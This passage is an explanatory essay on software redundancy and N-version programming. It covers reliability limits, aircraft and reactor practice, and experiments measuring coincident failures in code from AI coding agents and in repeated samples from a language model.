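The difficulty function is almost never known, so engineers cannot calculate how often two particular versions will fail together. They would have to measure it, but Butler and Finelli argue that this is impossible for the most critical systems. They define ultrareliability as fewer than one failure in ten million hours. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies tested at once would run for about 114 years, on average, before one failed.

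In Butler and Finelli's example, nearly all of the calculated reliability comes from the untested assumption that versions fail independently. Three versions run once a second with majority voting, and each fails on one run in a million, a rate that testers can measure. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with probability 3 × (0.000001)² × 3,600, or about one in a hundred million, during each hour. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can say only that the hourly probability lies between zero and about 0.01.

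Testing the assumption that versions fail independently takes as long as testing the system. Any coincident failure of two versions counts as a system failure, so the system cannot be more reliable than its worst pair. To show by testing pairs that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that each pair fails together less than once in a billion hours. The formula for system failure does not multiply a pair's failure probability by another small number, so knowing that each version is fairly reliable by itself doesn't help.

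A long test without any coincident failures can be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and a coincident failure occurs once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of about three in ten billion hours, but the true rate would be about 300 times higher.

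Butler and Finelli considered whether a better model could replace the independence assumption. Such a model would need a formula that links the rate of coincident failures to something testers can measure. They saw little hope of deriving one from basic laws, because programming errors come from human reasoning. Experiments could supply a formula only for versions unreliable enough to fail during the experiment, and nobody could check that it still held at much lower failure rates. For the same reason, no practical experiment can show that ultrareliable versions fail independently, although one like Knight and Leveson's can show that a set of versions does not. They did not rule out that someone might find a different formula whose terms are all measurable.

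Their argument is about what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service. A system may be ultrareliable without anyone being able to prove it, and diversity may have helped make it so. The argument is also much weaker where the requirement is lower. A reactor protection system acts only when something goes wrong, and the target for the one at Sizewell B in England was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 46,000 tests without a failure would give 99% confidence in that figure, and report that testers completed such a series at Sizewell. At that level, engineers can test a whole system directly, without assuming anything about how its versions fail.

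### Diversity in airliners

Airbus and Boeing made different choices about software. The Airbus A320 has five dissimilar flight-control computers running four different software packages, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. Bishop describes how Airbus arranges such computers in self-checking pairs. The two computers in a pair run different software. One monitors the other, and the pair shuts down if their outputs differ by more than a set margin. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over. The margin is necessary because two correct programs can calculate slightly different values.

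This arrangement detects an error when only one member of a pair makes it. If both make the same error, their outputs agree and the pair keeps operating. The Airbus design therefore depends on coincident failures being rare, but regulators did not have to accept a figure for how rare. Littlewood and colleagues report that the certification of the A320, A330 and A340 did not rely on software diversity, which was an additional reason for confidence.

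Boeing used different types of processor in the 777's flight computers, but not different versions of the software. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the aircraft's computing, electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. The three primary flight computers have dissimilar processors, and each computer transmits through its own channel. A design fault in one type of processor should therefore not affect the others, and Airbus also used dissimilar processors for this purpose. But a fault in the 777's common software could affect all three computers.

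Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing rejected software diversity because separate versions would have required limiting communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements, which state what the aircraft should do. Limiting it might have made coding errors less similar across versions but left more errors in the requirements, which affect every version.

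Experiments give this reasoning some support. Gmeiner and Voges compared three versions of a reactor-shutdown program, and 12 of the 104 faults they found came from the specification. Of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing, ten came from the specification. In the Project on Diverse Software, all the faults that the researchers found by comparing the finished programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. But most of these faults were in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the unclear passages differently. Separate versions can therefore expose an ambiguous requirement, but if a requirement is clear and wrong, every team will implement it as written. Computers that read the same faulty sensor will also share its error, whatever software they run.

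In later experiments, teams communicated indirectly by sending questions to a coordinator, who sent any correction of the specification to every team. This works better if the specification is already good. Teams in NASA's accelerometer experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in a later flight-control experiment.

The operating record does not show which company chose better. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse versions. But too few data were public to show whether a single version built with the same effort would have been less reliable.

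Some costs do not multiply with the number of versions. The company writes the requirements once, although it has to spend more on removing ambiguities. It can also save on testing by running the versions against each other and investigating every difference. In a repeat of the Project on Diverse Software, this method found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, where a fault counted as detected only if a majority of the versions were correct, it found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Managing several teams adds to the cost, as does delay when one of them falls behind.

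Comparing different programs can also restrict their design. If two trains approach a junction, one correct program may stop the first train while another stops the second. Acting on part of each answer could be dangerous. The versions must therefore compare results at agreed points and settle on one consistent set, which makes their designs more alike. Aircraft controls need less of this coordination, because each computer receives continual feedback from the aircraft's movement and small differences tend to correct themselves.

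A cheaper arrangement uses different software only in a backup computer. Military Embedded Systems describes a system of five computers, four running identical software and the fifth running a different program. The four identical computers guard against hardware failures, and the fifth guards against a fault in their shared software. This requires only two programs, but after such a fault the system depends on a single computer.

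### Diversity in reactors

Reactor designers can often avoid comparing programs. Canada's CANDU reactors use two different computer systems, each triggering its own shutdown mechanism. Either system can stop the reactor, so there is no voter between them. The two mechanisms also provide functional diversity, meaning that the channels achieve the same purpose by different physical means. A fault that prevents one mechanism from working need not affect the other. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that functional diversity does not guarantee that the programs in the two channels will fail independently. The people who write them may still find the same situations difficult.

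US rules require designers of reactor protection systems to use diversity "to the extent practical". For digital controls, the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) identifies three sources of vulnerability in redundant equipment: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and hidden dependencies or interactions, especially where systems are connected or share resources. Engineers cannot test every way such controls might fail, except in fairly simple systems. The guidance also covers failures that make equipment act when it should not, since a software fault could start a pump or close a valve in every channel at once.

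The NRC revised its policy on these failures in 2023. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) explains that a company that wants to install a digital system must analyse each common-cause failure the system might suffer. The company must then show that it can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little to the plant's risk. If the failure is a significant risk and other measures are not adequate, the company must provide a diverse means of protection and document why the same cause is unlikely to disable it.

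That diverse means can perform a different function that also keeps the plant safe, so it does not have to be a second version of the program. It can be a manual control if the operators would have enough time to use it. It need not meet the full standards for safety equipment if its quality is good enough for the job. Some plants already have a separate system for shutting down the reactor if the normal one fails, and they may count this as the diverse means if the same fault cannot disable it. Using that system can cost much less than developing new software.

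The policy also requires displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core. These must be independent of the digital system and different enough from it that the same cause is unlikely to disable both. A company may propose another approach if the plant's design is equally safe. A manual switch protects against a fault in the automatic program, just as it protected against the jammed breakers at Salem, but it works only if operators receive correct information and respond in time.

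Since 2023, companies have had more freedom to use risk estimates in place of diversity. The NRC's staff proposed allowing them to leave out diverse automatic protection in some cases, and the commissioners approved the proposal with edits. Plants can now spend less on systems that are less important to safety. Under the guidance, the system that shuts down the reactor should get a more rigorous analysis than a chiller that cools the control room. But according to the same guidance, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a software common-cause failure is. A company that argues that it doesn't need a diverse system because the risk is small may therefore be relying on an estimate that is very hard to check.

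The rules may change again. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing that would affect almost every stage of a plant's life and make more use of risk estimates.

Even where the NRC requires diversity, it has no validated way to measure how diverse a design is. An earlier NRC report presented a method for scoring the differences between two systems, but nobody has benchmarked it. Under the current guidance, reviewers therefore should not accept such a score as the only evidence that two systems are diverse enough.

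## The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early tool for producing extra versions of a program cheaply with language models. The tool has a model rewrite a function in several ways and keeps only the variants that a checker proves equivalent to the original. These variants protect against compiler faults, because the compiler may translate one variant wrongly and another correctly. But they all inherit any design fault in the original function.

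Versions written from a specification might avoid that problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating Knight and Leveson's launch-interceptor experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model running inside software that lets it create files, run programs and correct its own work.

### The 1986 specification, 48 new programs

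The experiment used 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers with limited precision, much as the students had.

Forty-eight programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. The Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program.

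The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and a reference program checked their outputs by the 1986 rules. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so a mistake in the reference program is unlikely to explain the results.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. The difference is 29 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

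| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that failed at least once | 21 | 21 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs with coincident failures | 1,255 | 429 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Most versions failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| How often a second version fails when the first has | 1.8% | about 15% |
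| Gain from a majority vote of three | 19 times | 3 times |

Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 versions failed at least once, but the table in Knight and Leveson's original paper shows 21. The 18 and the 15% in the right-hand column follow from the counts Ron and colleagues published.

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', although The Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the one in 1986. The agents' failures overlapped much more, by both measures in the last two rows of the table. Those measures give a better comparison than the ratio of actual to expected coincident failures, which is 3.7 for the agents and ten for the students. The agents' ratio is misleadingly low because their worst program failed so often that it alone accounts for most of the coincidences expected by chance. Without it, the expected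 number falls to about 31, while the actual number stays at 429.

### The wrong circle

Nearly all the coincident failures came from one fault. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program can check this by finding the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three.

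The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle greater than 90 degrees. Otherwise, the smallest circle has the triangle's longest side as its diameter, and the circle through all three points is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius in the launch condition is 6, the faulty program reports that the points do not fit.

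The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs had this fault and failed on the same 419 inputs. Eight were in Rust, five in Python and five in Pascal. Sixteen of the 18 failed on no other input. The fault probably causes so few failures because an input can contain up to 100 echoes, and another group of three that really doesn't fit will often make the condition true anyway.

Among programs that failed, changing the language or the agent system made little difference to how often two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 55% of pairs written in different languages and 63% of pairs in the same language. The figures were 55% for pairs from different agent systems and 65% for pairs from the same system. But the systems differed in how often they produced faulty programs, and none of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed on any of the million inputs.

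Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in the specification. That is convincing for a smaller group of failures, in which the specification did not say how to measure an angle and two methods gave different answers in borderline cases. It is less convincing for the circle failures, because the requirement to check whether points fit inside a circle of a given radius is clear enough, and 30 of the programs handled it correctly on every input where the others failed. The fault looks more like the gaps in geometry knowledge that Knight and Leveson found among their students.

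Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, suggests that different models may share weaknesses, as people who were taught similarly do. This is plausible because models from different companies learn from much of the same public code and text, but the experiment cannot show where the agents got the wrong circle. The specification has been public since the 1980s, so some models may also have seen other people's solutions.

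### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and calculated how often a majority vote in each group would fail. On average, a single version failed 387 times in a million and a majority vote failed 131 times, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

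One program accounted for 10,469 (56%) of the 18,597 failures used to calculate the average for a single version. Without that program, a single version would fail 173 times on average and a vote of three would fail 123 times, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of only 1.4.

It helps to separate the failures on the 419 shared inputs from all the others:

| Source of failures | Average for one version | Average for a vote of three |
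|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | about 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting prevented almost all failures from isolated faults but did little about those from the shared fault. The shared fault was in 37.5% of the programs, and 31% of the groups of three (5,406 groups) had at least two programs with it. Those groups voted wrongly on all 419 inputs, which accounts for nearly every remaining failure.

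Using larger groups would help, but only slowly. About 27% of groups of five would still have a majority with the wrong circle. A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on every input, because only 21 ever failed. If the fault had been in 30 programs instead of 18, adding voters would have made the result worse.

Voting did protect against picking a very bad program, since no group failed more than 419 times. More testing would also have protected against this. The worst program, which failed on about 1% of inputs, passed 200 random tests. Such a program has a 12% chance of doing so, but almost no chance of passing 2,000. A program with only the circle fault would still have about a 43% chance of passing 2,000 tests.

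A better use of cheap versions may be to compare them before choosing one. On the 419 inputs, 18 programs gave a wrong answer and 30 gave the right one. Five programs chosen at random would include both kinds 91% of the time, and their disagreement would expose the fault if an engineer ran them on enough inputs. The engineer could then correct it, whereas a voter would accept the more common answer.

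All these figures come from one small specification and one run of each combination of agent, model and language. The circle fault might appear in more or fewer programs if the runs were repeated, and the experiment cannot show how much of the variation between agents is due to chance.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment with far more tasks, 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, which produced about 200,000 programs across all twelve models.

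Nogueira and colleagues started with a collection of 1,651 problems. They removed problems with short solutions and those that were too easy or too hard for earlier models, since programs that all pass or all fail reveal little about diversity. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases on average, which are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted size. Before measuring anything, the researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

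They then simulated majority votes of three and five. A vote succeeded on a problem only if it gave the right result on every test. Comparing success rates alone would mix up the quality of the programs with their diversity, so Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible gain each vote achieved:

effectiveness = (V − S) / (I − S)

Here V is the success rate of the vote, S is the average success rate of its members on their own, and I is the success rate the vote would have if the members failed independently. Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems on average, a vote with independent failures would solve 90%, and the actual vote solves 84%. Voting has then gained 4 of a possible 10 percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.4. A value of 1 means that voting did as well as it would have with independent failures, and a negative value means that it lowered the success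 rate.

On average, a single program scored 0.88, a vote of three scored 0.90 and a vote of five scored 0.91. Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so adding two more programs barely changed the share of the available gain that voting achieved.

The next table compares votes among programs that share a model, language or prompt with votes that mix at least two.

| What varies | Three, all the same | Three, mixed | Five, all the same | Five, mixed |
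|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using several models helped most. With one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and each of the twelve models did better in a mixed group of three than when grouped with more of its own programs. Changing the language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered.

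The choice of models also made a large difference. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Two weaker models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen 2.5 Coder, had negative effectiveness with five programs.

A mixed group of models can be highly effective and still score lower than one of its members alone. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97 when their programs voted together, but GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore recommend testing the strongest single model before building a system with several versions. Hatton's critics made a similar point about human programmers, but the best version is easier to find with AI models because one model can be tested on hundreds of problems.

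### Edge cases and hidden common faults

For each pair of faulty programs, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected by chance. The average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The proportion of pairs with a statistically significant overlap rose from 66% on ordinary tests to 72% on edge cases. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs more than doubled, from 0.36 to 0.78.

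Edge cases probably do make programs more likely to fail together, since they test a few specific difficulties that many programs miss. But some of the increase comes from the measure, which grows with the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests, the excess cannot go above 3, even for two programs that fail on the same ones. With twice as many edge cases, it can go higher.

To explain the overlaps, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, many programs counted step by step instead of using a direct formula, and all of them timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this kind of timeout, and the strongest models wrote none.

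Other common faults were harder to spot. For a problem about which values connect on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Comparing only the failed tests would make these programs look more diverse than they were. The different patterns still help with voting, because a vote can succeed when the programs fail on different inputs.

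Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are short and clearly specified. But short problems also leave programs less room to differ, as Knight and Leveson's critics said, so failures in larger programs could be more or less independent. The contest problems date from 2021 or earlier and may be in the models' training data. The study also left out the largest models, and several of those it tested were small or already old when it appeared. Ron and colleagues used stronger models, but newer ones have since surpassed them.

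### Why other studies find larger gains

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results for three problems from the contest site that van der Meulen used. They compared programs written by 14 models with programs that people had submitted before language models existed. For pairs in which only one program has to work, they calculated how many times rarer failure became with the second program.

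| Problem and failure probability of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with an AI program worked best in both rows. On about three quarters of the test inputs for "3n+1", human programs failed around 43% of the time, while programs by commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this kind of difference in difficulty makes a mixed pair useful.

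Another, simpler reason for the large ratios is that Almeida and colleagues studied reliable programs by removing the worst ones step by step, which left pools made up mostly of perfect programs. If 1% of the programs in a pool are faulty, one in 10,000 random pairs contains two faulty programs. Adding a second program then makes failure 100 times rarer, even if every faulty program has the same fault. In the launch-interceptor experiment, over a third of the programs had the circle fault, so the gain was small. Almeida and colleagues warn that results for the most reliable pools can depend on a single remaining type of fault.

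They also found that pairing programs written in different languages helped a great deal. For "3n+1", pairs of AI-written C++ and Java programs did even better, at one level of reliability, than they would have if their failures were independent. But the circle fault appeared in all three languages. This may be because a second language helps with mistakes that the first one encourages, such as the loop errors that van der Meulen found in C and C++, but not with a mistake in geometry.

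Prompting may also be able to produce more variety than Nogueira and colleagues got from it. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) estimated how many distinct algorithms appear in sets of solutions to 1,000 contest problems. Human solutions contained about 14 per problem, while 50 solutions from the most varied of 24 models contained about five. The best prompting methods reached about 70% of human diversity, and one model with a suitable method gave more variety than pooling ordinary answers from all 24. One method was to ask the model repeatedly for a solution different from its earlier ones. Jangra and Muresan did not measure whether the programs failed on different inputs, and a different algorithm can still mishandle the same special case.

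*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) provides some evidence from larger software. It compares the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The top-ranked agents all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51. They may have failed those 51 in different ways, in which case comparing their answers could at least have shown that something was wrong. But no vote among them could have produced a correct solution, because none of them had written one.

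## Many answers from one AI model

The simplest way to build redundancy out of a language model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency, and it can greatly improve accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, an older model, got 56.5% of grade-school math problems right with one answer and 74.4% with the most common of 40 answers.

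Voting can help only if the answers differ. Random sampling is one source of difference. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely piece of text. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely piece, so instances with the same prompt behave much like copies of a deterministic program. At higher temperatures, one unlucky word early in a chain of reasoning can cause errors in the rest, but another instance will probably avoid it, much as a retry avoided Gray's transient faults. Instances can also read different documents or get different results from tools such as a search engine, but they always have the same weights.

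### Variance and bias

Statisticians divide error into variance and bias. Variance is the scatter of answers around the model's typical answer, and bias is the typical answer's distance from the correct one. Averaging many answers from the same model reduces the variance but not the bias.

Suppose a model faces questions with two possible answers. On 90% of the questions, each of its answers is right with probability 0.9. On the other 10%, each is right with probability 0.2. A single answer is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the time.

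| Number of votes | Right on the easier 90% | Right on the harder 10% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 89.8% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 0.04% | 90.0% |

Five votes remove most of the errors on the easier questions, and more votes add almost nothing. Total accuracy briefly rises just above 90% because a small panel still gets a few of the harder questions right by luck. This happens less often with larger panels, so accuracy settles at 90%.

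This is Eckhardt and Lee's model again, with questions in place of inputs and sampled answers in place of programs. The probability that two answers are both wrong is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.073, so when the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 0.073/0.17 = 43% of the time.

An error can count as variance or bias depending on what the user lets vary between instances. A misleading document can cause bias if it is in every instance's prompt, but only variance if each instance searches for its own sources and few of them find it. The shared prompt is a coupling factor that the user can remove, unlike the shared weights.

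### How much of the error is variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts in several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions they also varied the examples in the prompt, so the variance they measured includes some effects of context. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model makes the same error every time, and 1 if all of its errors are inconsistent.

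The calculation is easiest to follow for a result that is simply right or wrong, such as whether a program passes a test. Score a right result as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the squared distance from 1 as the error. If the result is right with probability p, the average error is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The squared bias is the probability that two independent samples are both wrong. Over a set of questions, error-incoherence in this version is therefore the probability that a second sample is right when the first is wrong. In the example above, the squared bias is 0.073 and the variance is 0.097, so error-incoherence is 0.097/0.17, or 57%.

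Hägele and colleagues used this squared error for programming tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related measure based on the probabilities that models gave to each option. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. This could be because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were still much less consistent, although they were about as accurate on average.

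Voting may therefore remove a larger share of errors on long tasks than on short ones. But bias also grew with reasoning length, though more slowly than variance, so the errors that voting cannot remove became more common too.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases.

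To test repetition directly, the researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each answer gave a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 and compared groups of the same size. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in the group, and the bias did not change. This is what the mathematics predicts for independent samples:

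error with E samples = squared bias + variance / E

In the example, the error falls from 0.170 with one sample to 0.092 with five and 0.076 with 32, but cannot fall below 0.073.

Averaging and voting treat bias differently. On the harder questions in the example, an average gives the right answer a probability of about 0.2, so the user can see some doubt. A vote reports only the most common answer. If that answer is wrong, the vote discards the occasional right answers along with the rest of the variance. Hägele and colleagues note that when error is measured by counting wrong answers, variance increases the error if the most common answer is right and reduces it if that answer is wrong.

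They measured models from 2025 on tasks with known correct results, and newer models may have a different balance of variance and bias. They were more broadly concerned with whether advanced AI will fail erratically or by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would be a form of bias. They also point out that repetition is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, since its actions can be irreversible. For example, if one instance deletes a file, a later vote cannot prevent the deletion.

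### A million steps without an error

Voting before each action avoids that problem. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with a few more.

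The researchers gave each move to a new instance of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each instance received the position of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Each instance returned its move and the resulting position, which the next instance received.

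Suppose each instance is right with probability p = 0.999. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all wrong samples give the same wrong answer. The probability that the right answer wins is then

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

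To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by j + k votes to j. Its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. If every vote is reversed, the wrong answer wins by the same score, and the probability becomes pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ, which is the original multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. This factor is the same for every such sequence, so the odds of a wrong result against a right one are ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ to 1, which gives the formula.

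| Probability that one sample is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 99.9999999% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 30.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% |

At p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error 999 times rarer, which allows a task about a thousand times longer with the same chance of success. The number of samples also rises slowly, because almost every move needs only as many samples as the required lead.

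When p is below 0.5, the same formula gives a lower chance of a right answer as the required lead grows. At p = 0.4, a lead of three reduces that chance from 40% to 23%. A single move like this would limit the whole task to a 23% chance of success, however reliable the other million moves were. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict whether the task will succeed.

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. The task was close to an ideal case for identical copies because the model had the correct rule in its prompt, every move was small and had one right answer, and software could compare answers exactly. The researchers say they were testing whether the model could carry out a plan, and they left the harder problem of devising one for later work. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment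 showed that identical copies can remove almost all of a model's random slips when the model usually gets each step right.

### Errors the samples shared

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it got none of them wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each run had about ten errors and each error had a 10% chance of recurring, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no repeats.

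The full run of a million moves was large enough to reveal shared errors. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and used software to repair badly formatted ones.

Discarding long answers removed some of the shared errors. Answers over about 700 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter answers. In one case, the model misread the position and then kept contradicting itself until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, so the main benefit of discarding them was that fewer moves had two wrong votes. For the full run, the researchers discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens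 or in the wrong format and sampled another.

*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) also uses the length of answers to improve voting and cites several studies in which longer answers were less accurate. But length is not always a reliable sign of error, since Hägele and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between longer and shorter answers to the same question.

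One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a vote would practically never last that long, so the model must have been much less reliable on this move. The sample answers suggest that it misread the order of the disks. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The right move was to put disk 2 on another peg. In the wrong answers, the model took disk 14 to be on top and moved disk 13 onto it.

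The right answer may also have led partly by luck, because the wrong samples agreed on the move but recorded the new position in two different ways, which split their votes between two answers. The researchers drew more samples and confirmed that its lead kept growing. They could not explain why a few moves had such high error rates when most similar ones did not. They suggest that rewording the prompt between samples might help, much as Ammann and Knight altered the inputs to their programs.

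### Where more votes stop helping

On most questions, a model can give many different wrong answers, which makes voting more effective than the two-answer formulas suggest. If 30% of samples give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right one will easily win a large vote. In the long run, the right answer only has to be the most common one, even if it falls short of a majority. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common. On every other question, the accuracy of voting approaches zero.

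They measured this limit with published records of repeated sampling. In one set, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, had answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, but nearly all of the gain came from the first 64 samples. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in most of the problems that voting got right, wrong answers outnumbered right ones but were scattered.

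At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems. If a user can check answers, for example by running tests on a program, one right answer is enough, as in a redundant system that needs only one working channel. Without a check, the user has to rely on the vote, which was right about half as often. The gap was smaller for a larger model, Llama-3-8B, on easier, grade-school problems. The model got 77% right with one answer and 87% with voting, and at least one of its 10,000 answers was right on almost every problem.

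Much stronger models can also vary widely between attempts. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 tried 100 questions 20 times each. It was right in only 15% of its attempts but solved 44 of the questions at least once. On those 44, it was right about seven times in 20 on average, so a vote could find many of the correct answers only if the wrong answers differed from one another.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on many individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. Many of these losses must have been small, since a question that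 the model gets right 5% of the time can lose only five percentage points. The largest gains were 66 and 70 points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46. Llama-3-8B did barely better than guessing among four options, so it is a poor guide to more capable models. Bahuguna tried to include three models trained to reason at length, but could not get enough usable answers from them on a small budget.

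### Agreement on wrong answers

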